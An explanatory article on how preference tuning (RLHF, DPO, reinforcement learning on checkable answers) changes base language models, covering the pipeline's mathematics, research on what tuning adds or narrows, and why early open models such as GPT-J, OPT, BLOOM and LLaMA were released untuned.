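# Open release of preference-tuned language models: what stands in the way, and how they differ from base models

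## What is a base model, and what does preference tuning add?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they produce a base model by training the network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. In the second, post-training, they train the same network further to behave like an assistant, which answers questions, follows instructions and stops at a sensible point. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from one kind of post-training, preference tuning, which trains the model on judgements about which of several answers is better. The result is a preference-tuned model, or tuned model for short.

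Open release means that a developer puts some or all of the results of its work online for anyone to download. The first large models released this way were mostly base models. Tuned models are now easy to find, but developers often keep the judgements and procedures used to tune them private. How much this matters depends on what preference tuning does to a base model and how many separate things it requires.

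### Predicting text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or chunks of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Picking one, appending it and repeating the process produces a completion of any length. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that really came next in the training text. A large model has billions of these parameters. Nathan Lambert, who helped build several of the open tuned models, says in *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training that pretraining usually uses 5 trillion to more than 50 trillion tokens. He calls the resulting model a "glorified autocomplete" and credits pretraining with its knowledge of the world, fluency and broad capabilities.

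Both descriptions are fair, because the objective does not distinguish a question that should be answered from one that is simply followed by other text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report a clear example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They showed GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters, a short Python function and asked what the list C in it was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, such as "to store the value of C[0]", and chose none of them. InstructGPT, the tuned version of the same model, explained in a short paragraph that the list holds the values of the binomial coefficient while the function runs.

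The four options are a good prediction of what comes next, since a question like that often appears in an exam. The example is limited evidence, though, because the team picked the prompt to illustrate the behaviour, GPT-3 answers the question about half the time, and InstructGPT's explanation is not quite correct. GPT-3 also continues prompts instead of answering them when the subject isn't code. Asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3 may respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing more phrases of that kind.

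So a base model can contain an answer and still not give it. Users work around this by writing a text in which the answer is the likely continuation, such as a few questions with their answers followed by a new question. Two of the InstructGPT researchers held a competition to find the best lead-in for GPT-3's prompts, spending an hour each on the search. The difference between the two kinds of model has narrowed a little since 2022. Lambert notes that base models are becoming more flexible through better data mixtures and midtraining, a late phase of pretraining on targeted data. But his own recent example shows a base model still continuing past the answer. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model built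 on that base, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

### The classic pipeline

InstructGPT became the template for preference tuning, and its pipeline is still the clearest example of the steps involved. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers and took most of its prompts from customers trying out earlier models.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Labellers wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The loss is the one from pretraining, applied to different text:

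loss = − Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Here x is the prompt, y is the example answer, and the sum runs over the answer's tokens. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2*, so that the model learns to write answers rather than prompts. They also mark who is speaking and where each turn ends with special tokens, so that the model learns when to stop. A model can evidently get worse at predicting example answers while producing answers that people like more. By the usual measure, loss on held-out examples, OpenAI's SFT models were overfitting after one pass through the data, but people liked the answers better after more passes, and OpenAI made 16.

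The next step is to collect preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Developers collect these because a person can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than write a good one. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked labellers to rank between four and nine model-written answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. "Better" is relative. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, every answer in a comparison may be wrong, and the model can still learn from the one that is less wrong. The labels are also noisy, as the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

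A pair records which answer won but carries no score, and the last stage of the pipeline needs a score for any answer the model might write. The reward model supplies it. OpenAI took an SFT model, removed the final layer that produces token probabilities, and trained what remained to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. To get from pairs to numbers it relied on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between two items. Each item has a positive strength, and A beats B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as e^r, where r may be any number, turns this into

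P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.2. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller would choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters. A single score therefore has no meaning by itself, and OpenAI had to choose a zero point. It shifted the scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged 0.

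Training the reward model means minimising −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser) over the pairs. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. The formula assumes that everyone judges quality on the same scale, a simplification that Lambert calls a useful approximation that worked in early systems and stayed in use. When Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the groups they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. The drop is small, at least among labellers recruited and instructed by the same company.

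The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (PPO, proximal policy optimisation, in OpenAI's case) adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 customer prompts for this stage and no new human labels, because the reward model replaces the labellers. The whole sequence is called RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer can also repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers and training a new reward model on them.

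### Why the objective contains a penalty

The reinforcement learning stage does not maximise the score alone. Its objective is

expected reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

The starting model is usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. To estimate it, the developer samples answers from the model in training and averages log p_tuned(y | x) − log p_start(y | x) over them. The result is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and large if the tuned model often writes things that the starting model would almost never write. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

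The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point because the reward model only approximates human judgement, based on a limited set of answers. Its scores are most reliable for text resembling those answers. Without the penalty, training will drift towards text that the reward model overrates and that no labeller ever saw. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists the resulting failures: repeated text, sudden switches of language, runs of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer. Staying close to the starting model also protects the fluency and knowledge gained in pretraining.

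The objective has an exact solution. The best possible tuned model takes each answer's probability under the starting model, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the starting model writes only the two answers from before, with scores of 1.2 and 0.2, and writes them equally often, the tuned model writes the better one 73% of the time with β at 1, 52% with β at 10, and more than 99.99% with β at 0.1. If the starting model instead writes the better answer only 1% of the time, tuning with β at 1 raises that to just under 3%. An answer that the starting model would never write stays at zero whatever its score, because preference tuning under this objective only reweights what the model could already produce.

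OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, also says that tuning "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting. It argues that tuning had little room to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That inference is reasonable for the 2022 pipeline but applies less well to current models, because developers now spend far more compute on every stage of post-training, and much of the increase goes to a stage that InstructGPT did not have.

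### Imitation, preferences and checkable answers

People often use "instruction-tuned", "preference-tuned" and "RLHF" as if they were interchangeable. The differences lie in where the training signal comes from.

Instruction tuning by imitation alone stops after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model learns to copy, token by token, answers written by people or other models, and its training includes no answers marked as worse. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions, and had labellers compare the results with their own SFT model. The FLAN version won 29.8% of those comparisons and the T0 version 26.8%, while InstructGPT, trained with their full pipeline, won 73.4%.

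Much of the spread comes from the prompts rather than from any advantage of preferences over imitation. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while classification and question answering, the main tasks in the academic collections, made up only about 18%. The SFT model was also trained purely by imitation, but on prompts like the customers', so InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against it is a better estimate of what the preference stages added. Labellers who had produced none of the training data ranked the models in much the same way, which makes it less likely that the figure reflects the tastes of the original 40 labellers.

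Reinforcement learning on checkable answers keeps the last stage of the pipeline but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or running code against tests. The check doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, so the method works only where a program can decide whether an answer is correct. Lambert gives the example of a partly checkable prompt, a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check the letters, but the quality of the poem is a matter of preference.

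Reinforcement learning of this kind also differs from imitation in its effects. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert reports an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned to navigate streets using directions such as "north" and was then tested using left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. The experiment involved no human preferences, and a single navigation task is weak evidence for a general rule, but the drop shows that what a model learns by imitation can fail to carry over to a changed task.

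The KL penalty matters less when a program judges the outputs, because a program is harder to fool than a reward model. Most implementations of RLHF still had the penalty as of 2026. Recent recipes for training agents, which work through long tasks with software tools, have begun to drop it. Lambert gives GLM-5 and the Kimi line from K2 to K3 as examples. His own team tried a small penalty on an agent that works in a computer terminal. With it, training collapsed less severely but rewards were lower, and the final recipe set β to zero.

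Current post-training mixes all three kinds. According to Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, the Allen Institute for AI's open Olmo 3 models go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO (direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model), then reinforcement learning. Developers also use parts of one method in another. For example, they can build preference pairs automatically by pairing a correct solution to a maths problem with an incorrect one. In rejection sampling, the model writes many answers, a reward model picks the best, and the developer fine-tunes the model to imitate those.

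In 2022, the human feedback in OpenAI's RLHF came from people the company had hired and trained. According to Lambert, much of the feedback now comes from other language models, and many teams new to the method skip human data altogether, either generating preference labels with a model (AI feedback) or downloading a reward model that somebody else has trained. A developer who reports using RLHF may therefore mean only that it trained against a reward model, with no new human labels. Human judgements may still have gone into earlier data, such as the data behind a borrowed reward model, but the developer may never have seen them.

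### What a release can contain

Each stage of the pipeline leaves something behind that a developer can publish or keep.

| Part | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Base weights | Run the text predictor, or start their own post-training from it |
| Tuned weights | Run the assistant, or train it further |
| Stage checkpoints (the saved weights after each stage of post-training) | Compare the model before and after a single stage |
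| Reward model | Score answers, and tune other models against the same scores |
| Preference data | Fit a new reward model, and examine which prompts and judgements shaped the tuning |
| Labeller instructions | Find out what counted as "better", and collect more data by the same rules |
| Code and settings | Repeat the training, down to the value of β |

A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters, whatever else the developer withholds. The first or second row of the table is enough for that. A model has an open recipe if the developer also publishes the data, code and settings, so that others can repeat the training and change one thing at a time. Tuned weights alone do not allow this. Someone who downloads only the tuned model can observe that it refuses a request or flatters the user, but cannot tell whether that behavior came from the example answers, the preference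 pairs or the reinforcement learning, and cannot recover the base model from the tuned weights.

In practice, developers sometimes release what is listed in some rows but not others. OpenAI published InstructGPT's method and its instructions to labellers, which other teams still use as a template, but offered the weights only through its paid service. Olmo 3 is far more open. Its base models can be downloaded, and Wolfe judges its materials for open research to be among the most comprehensive so far. Even so, as of 2026 Lambert counted no open model whose developer had released all of its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

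## How large is the gap between a base model and its tuned version?

No single figure describes the gap, because tuning can make a model better for some uses and worse for others. A person who types a question and reads the reply will usually find the tuned version far more useful. But a researcher who can sample a hundred answers to each problem and check them with a program may find that the base model solves more problems. Tuning also narrows the range of answers a model gives, which matters to anyone who wants varied ideas or uses the model's probabilities as a measure of confidence.

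### What people prefer to read

The best-known measurement of usefulness dates from 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues compared answers from InstructGPT and GPT-3. Their labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the tuned one won 85% of the comparisons. A carefully chosen prompt with examples helped GPT-3, but the tuned model of the same size still won 71%.

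The judges were the contractors who had supplied the training data, though outside labellers broadly agreed with them. The prompts came from OpenAI customers whose requests were not used in training. However, the customers had written them for an early InstructGPT model, so they were often plain instructions, which GPT-3 handles badly, and this could favour the tuned model. The team therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The result barely changed, except that the larger tuned models did slightly worse.

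A tuned model that people prefer isn't necessarily better at everything. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats falsehoods, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT that people had preferred to the much larger GPT-3 was slightly less truthful than an untuned GPT-3 of its own size. Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, though OpenAI recovered much of that loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last stage of training. People can therefore strongly prefer a tuned model's answers even if tuning has given it no new ability.

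### Does tuning teach a model anything?

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the most quoted answer, the superficial alignment hypothesis ("alignment" here means post-training). It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough. The team fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and answers, without preference data or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for creative writing, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an academic collection.

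Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with commercial assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These figures include ties, and the researchers wrote 230 of the 300 prompts themselves. Even so, LIMA was competitive with products built on far larger datasets after tuning on only 1,000 examples.

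Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the places where tuning changes what a model writes. They had a tuned model write an answer, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far and checked how it ranked the tuned model's token. Over 1,000 examples with Llama 2, the base model ranked the same token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. In the answers from three pairs of models, 5 to 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Many of these tokens expressed style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", while the facts in the answers were mostly in places where the two models agreed.

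The percentages make the models look more alike than they are in use. The base model always saw what the tuned model had written so far, so it never had to start an answer itself. Once a reply has begun with "Thank you for asking! The", the base model is likely to continue with an answer. Lin and colleagues found the largest differences in the first few tokens, which fits this explanation. The percentages also give every token the same weight, although a single "cannot" can turn an answer into a refusal.

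Their second experiment is a better test because the base model has to write the whole answer itself. Their method, called URIAL, puts the same 1,011-token text in front of every question. The text describes a helpful assistant and gives three example exchanges. OpenAI models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. The averages were as follows.

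| Base model | Base with a plain question template | Base with URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the prompt, the smallest base model closed about nine tenths of the gap to its tuned version, and the other two scored higher than theirs. Style may explain part of this, because Lin and colleagues wrote the three examples in the polite, list-heavy style of ChatGPT and used models from the same company to score the responses, though human judges agreed with those models on 87.8% of paired comparisons. Lin and colleagues also say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

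The result was weaker on a different test. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, which consists of two-turn conversations and had supplied only 8% of the questions in the original test. On the first turn, base models with URIAL came close to their official tuned versions but matched them only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. They did significantly worse on the second turn, perhaps because the prompt contains no example of a longer conversation.

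Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) challenged the hypothesis with a maths test in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the maths version 46.5%. GPT-4o, asked to compare their answers to the same problems, preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the maths version's 0.24% of the time. A judge can evidently prefer a chatty wrong answer to a terse right one, which casts some doubt on the evidence for both LIMA and URIAL.

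The same researchers sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added more examples, up to the full 7,500. This refutes the claim that a handful of examples brings a model to its best performance. It is much weaker evidence that the base model lacked the ability, because a model can have an ability and still need thousands of examples to use it reliably. All of this training was imitation of worked solutions, so the results leave open what preference pairs can teach.

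Much of the dispute therefore comes down to what it means for an ability to be "already there". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose to measure it in bits:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it can use the model weights θ

The program includes whatever someone adds to the model, whether a prompt, a training set or changed weights, so LIMA and URIAL are both ways of writing a short program. No procedure is guaranteed to find the shortest program, so the team could report only the shortest ones it found. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph, were enough to get strong performance from SmolLM3 and Olmo 3. But getting the best performance from a base checkpoint typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut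 this by several orders of magnitude.

Both sides can cite this as support. Strong performance first becomes possible after pretraining, in line with the hypothesis, but the user of a base model may have to supply a lot of information to get it. That is a substantial gap for anyone without a suitable training set, even if tuning adds no new knowledge.

### One attempt or many

There is another way to find out what a model can do, which is to let it try repeatedly. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, then

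pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark's score is the average over its problems. In practice researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong.

Suppose a test contains two equally common types of problem. The tuned model solves the first type 90% of the time and never solves the second. The base model solves each type 20% of the time.

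| Samples | Tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 20% |
| 2 | 49.5% | 36% |
| 3 | 49.95% | 48.8% |
| 4 | just under 50% | 59% |
| 10 | 50% | 89.3% |

The tuned model is more than twice as likely to be right on the first try, but with four or more samples the base model is more likely to produce at least one right answer. The tuned model is clearly the better choice for a user who reads only one answer. The base model's lead helps only users who can tell which answer is right, for example by running code against tests. The case for the tuned model is even stronger when a system has to work every time, since the chance that all four samples are right is 33% for the tuned model and 0.16% for the base model.

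A similar effect occurs in real training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tracked a model during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. Adding a small KL penalty, which should keep a model near its starting point, left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. Drawing 32 answers per prompt during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still eventually overtook the trained one.

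*Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns, however, that when a problem has few possible answers, a model sampled enough times (a large k) will hit on the right one by chance. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition, a common test in this literature, are whole numbers below a thousand, so a base model whose guesses vary widely can score higher at large k without reasoning any better.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the problem by testing models as agents, on tasks that require a series of correct actions. It compared 14 base models with the tuned versions released by the same developers. The models came from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families and ranged from 3 to 35 billion parameters. The three benchmarks were WebShop, in which the model must buy a suitable product from a simulated online shop, and two tests of calling software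 tools, BFCL and ACEBench. Each model had up to 128 attempts at each task.

The tuned models usually led on the first attempt, and the base models overtook them in most settings as attempts accumulated. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on WebShop is the most striking case. Within 128 attempts the base model solved over 85% of the tasks and the tuned model 56%. Sorting the tasks by outcome shows where the difference came from:

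| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0% | 26% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44% |

Tuning made the model completely reliable on about a quarter of the tasks, but more than tripled the share it never solved. The base version of this Gemma model overtook its tuned version after about three attempts, while the base version of the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model had still not overtaken its tuned version after 128. Oh and colleagues suggest that a larger base model has more successful but rare behaviours to lose.

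The "sharpening tax" measures how much more a base model gains from retrying than its tuned version does. For a budget of K attempts, a model's gain is the difference between pass@K and pass@k, averaged over every k below K and divided by the model's failure rate on the first attempt. The tax is the base model's gain minus the tuned model's. In the example with two types of problem and K at 4, the gains are 0.30 and 0.03, so the tax is 0.27. With 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The base model didn't necessarily solve more tasks in all 36, because the tax is also positive when the tuned model reaches the same total in fewer attempts.

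The base models had help from a harness, a simple system prompt plus more forgiving rules for reading tool calls, which raised their average pass@32 on BFCL from 15% to 49%. The tuned models ran with each benchmark's default set-up because the harness lowered their scores. Oh and colleagues also switched off the tuned models' "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before acting, so the main figures don't describe these models as many people run them. Because the developers have not fully disclosed their training recipes, the results can't show which stage of post-training caused the sharpening.

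Some of the loss is avoidable. The same team trained an already tuned Qwen2.5 model to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Ordinary PPO raised pass@1 from 20.7% to 46.5% but cut pass@128 from 76.6% to 55.0%. When the team made the model's sampling more random on puzzles it kept failing and less random on those it had mastered, training raised pass@1 to 61.1% and cut pass@128 only to 69.7%.

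Reinforcement learning sometimes lets a model solve problems that its base model could not solve in the same number of attempts. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found this on a synthetic logic puzzle, and on AIME its trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts tested. It also reports that pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, is sensitive to sampling settings, which is a reason for caution about results on both sides. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains over the base model at 256 attempts when the training problems suit the limits of the model's ability, and these gains are more consistent than those from standard training. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) is weaker evidence. Its gains persist up to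 128 attempts, but the comparison is with a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and on the 2025 AIME problems the gains shrink from 8.3 points at 8 attempts to 1.2 at 128.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers the most convincing explanation for the disagreement. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Standard maths and coding problems fail the first condition because base models have seen so many of them, which would explain why the studies that report no new ability mostly used maths and code. This explanation fits the agent results less easily, since tool use is much rarer in pretraining text, but general post-training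 may not have met the second condition for those tasks.

Almost all of this work studies reinforcement learning on checkable answers or whole post-training pipelines. It supports the view that today's tuning mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks its base model could sometimes do, with exceptions where developers choose the training problems well. There is less evidence on preference tuning alone, though the mathematics of its objective suggests the same conclusion.

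### Narrower answers, and more confident ones

On open-ended requests, where no program can mark an answer as right, the same narrowing makes the tuned model's answers more alike. The formula for the best possible tuned model shows how this can arise. Suppose the starting model has ten equally likely openings for a story, and the reward model scores one of them a single point above the other nine. This preference is modest, since the reward model predicts that a labeller comparing the favourite with any one of the others would still choose the other 27% of the time. With β at 1, the tuned model uses the favourite 23% of the time. With β at 0.1, the same modest preference leads it to use the favourite 99.96% of the time.

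*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reviews earlier findings that RLHF makes a model's answers more alike, both across repeated answers to one prompt and across different prompts. The effect carries over to people who work with tuned models. Anderson and colleagues (2024) found that users who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with less distinct ideas. Verine and colleagues (2025) report that raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, doesn't restore the diversity that training removed.

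Some of the variety lost in tuning was worth little, because many of a base model's varied answers are bad. Shypula and colleagues (2025) measured variety only among high-quality answers and found that preference-tuned models had more of it than the other models. So a novelist looking for strange openings and a company that wants twenty usable slogans could reasonably choose different models.

The newest results suggest that the sameness of tuned models' answers begins before preference tuning. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) compared answers to open-ended questions after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and found that they were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning. The review of earlier work cites a 2025 study in which DPO caused the steepest drop in diversity, and another in which the chat template, the markers that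 separate the speakers' turns, reduced diversity by itself. These findings can all be true if supervised fine-tuning causes much of the narrowing and DPO adds to it in some training recipes. A developer who skips preference tuning but keeps supervised fine-tuning shouldn't expect to keep the base model's variety.

Preference tuning can also make a model overconfident. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, at least for the text it predicts, because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. The preference objective lacks this property. Suppose that on a set of questions the starting model gives answer A 70% and answer B 30%, and A is right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores A one point higher than B, the tuned model that maximizes the objective gives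 A 86% with β at 1 and more than 99.99% with β at 0.1. A is still right only 70% of the time, so the tuned model is badly overconfident. The size of this effect in a real model depends on its reward model, its β and how long it trains, so it has to be measured.

A model's written statements about its uncertainty can improve even if its probabilities get worse. When Ouyang and colleagues told models to answer TruthfulQA questions with "I have no comment" if they were not certain, the InstructGPT models tended to give that uninformative reply rather than a confident falsehood. GPT-3 was worse at this. Users who read only the text may therefore get a better indication of the tuned model's limits, but researchers who use token probabilities as confidence scores should check them again after tuning.

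### Base models that have already seen instructions

These comparisons are easiest to interpret when the base model has had no training on instructions. Lin and colleagues could assume this of the Llama 2 and Mistral models they used in 2023. The assumption is no longer safe, because many recent models released as "base" were trained on instructions paired with answers during midtraining, even though they were not tuned on preferences.

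Putting task examples into the last part of pretraining probably helps to narrow the gap in usefulness, but also makes it harder to tell where a model's abilities come from. If a base model solves a task after a short prompt, it may have learned how from ordinary text or from those examples. In the second case, the developer has merely moved some of the post-training to an earlier stage.

The sharpening results contain a possible example. On ACEBench, the base models solved 44% of the tasks on the first attempt and 89% within 32 attempts without the harness, and did slightly worse with it. Models that had never been trained on anything like tool calls would be unlikely to do so well, which suggests that the pretraining data included something similar. Alternatively, the benchmark may just accept loosely formatted answers. Oh and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right,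 because the models' developers have not published the full contents of the pretraining data. To find out what tuning added, researchers need a base model whose pretraining data they can search.

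## Why were the first large open models released without preference tuning?

The developers said they mostly wanted to give researchers a model like GPT-3 to study, and GPT-3 was a base model. Two other plausible explanations are that outsiders lacked preference data and that they lacked the code to train on it. These explanations come mainly from people who ran into both problems later, when they tried to build an open preference-tuned model.

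| Model | Developer | Released | Largest version | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 billion parameters | Anyone |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion | Anyone |
| OPT | Meta AI | May 2022 | 175 billion | Anyone, up to 66 billion; researchers on request for the largest |
| BLOOM | BigScience | mid-2022 | 176 billion | Anyone who accepted a "responsible AI" licence |
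| LLaMA | Meta AI | February 2023 | 65 billion | Researchers who applied |

### Models for researchers to study

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord who wanted to rebuild GPT-3. Their GPT-J performed about as well as a GPT-3 model of similar size, though Wang and Komatsuzaki warn in *GPT-J-6B* (2021) that test questions may have leaked into the training data of both. EleutherAI (2021) says safety research was a main motive from the start. The group argued that companies have an incentive to play down risks, so outsiders need models they can examine.

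Some people worried about misuse. Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, responded that models like GPT are simple and theoretically straightforward (InfoQ, 2021), presumably meaning that others would build them anyway. In his AI newsletter issue *The scaling will continue until performance saturates*, Clark (2021) didn't accept all of EleutherAI's arguments but was glad that the group had published them. He contrasted this with Google, which hardly acknowledged supplying some of the computing power.

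GPT-NeoX-20B had much the same purpose. Black, Biderman and colleagues (*GPT-NeoX-20B*, 2022) hoped it would help research on AI safety, on how models work internally, and on how abilities grow with size. They also released checkpoints from throughout pretraining so that others could study how the model learned. There was little demand for these at first, and EleutherAI later wrote that it had received no serious requests for them.

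Timing is enough to explain why neither GPT-J nor GPT-NeoX-20B was preference-tuned. GPT-J came out the year before OpenAI announced InstructGPT, and EleutherAI was already training GPT-NeoX-20B by November 2021. OpenAI had used human feedback earlier to train models that summarise text, but nobody had yet published a method for training a general assistant.

EleutherAI could have tuned GPT-NeoX-20B later in 2022, but by then several of its leaders had left for paid jobs, and the group was so quiet that members wondered whether it was over. According to a history of the group, it was hard to get unpaid people to do boring work. Writing example answers and ranking thousands of others is boring, so a lack of paid labour may be one reason EleutherAI didn't tune the model, although the group didn't say so.

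Meta deliberately released OPT without preference tuning, and its explanation is the most explicit. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model, when given a direct instruction or question, tended to write a dialogue beginning with those words instead of doing what they asked, and suggests that training in the style of InstructGPT might help. It also reports that the model readily produced toxic text. The paper lists InstructGPT's method among the available remedies but says that, because the main goal was to replicate GPT-3, "we choose not to apply these mitigations in this first release". A model that had already been tuned would have been a poor replica of GPT-3.

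BLOOM's developers wanted to open up the development of large models as well as their use. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) complain in *BLOOM* that most researchers had been shut out of developing large models and that most of these models were trained mainly on English. They aimed to release a multilingual model that performed about as well as recent systems and to document how they built it. BLOOM's training text covers 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience, the research collaboration that built the model, began with the company Hugging Face and language researchers in France, and more than 1,200 people eventually registered. A French public grant gave it time on a state-funded supercomputer, where training took about three and a half months on 384 graphics processors (GPUs).

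LLaMA came out almost a year after the InstructGPT paper, so timing can't explain why it was released without preference tuning. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) aimed to train models that performed well for the compute needed to run them, using only publicly available data. They trained for longer than was usual at the time, and their 13-billion-parameter model could run on a single GPU and beat the much larger GPT-3 on most tests. They hoped the release would help researchers make models more robust and less toxic. They ran only one instruction-tuning experiment because, they said, it was not the focus of the paper.

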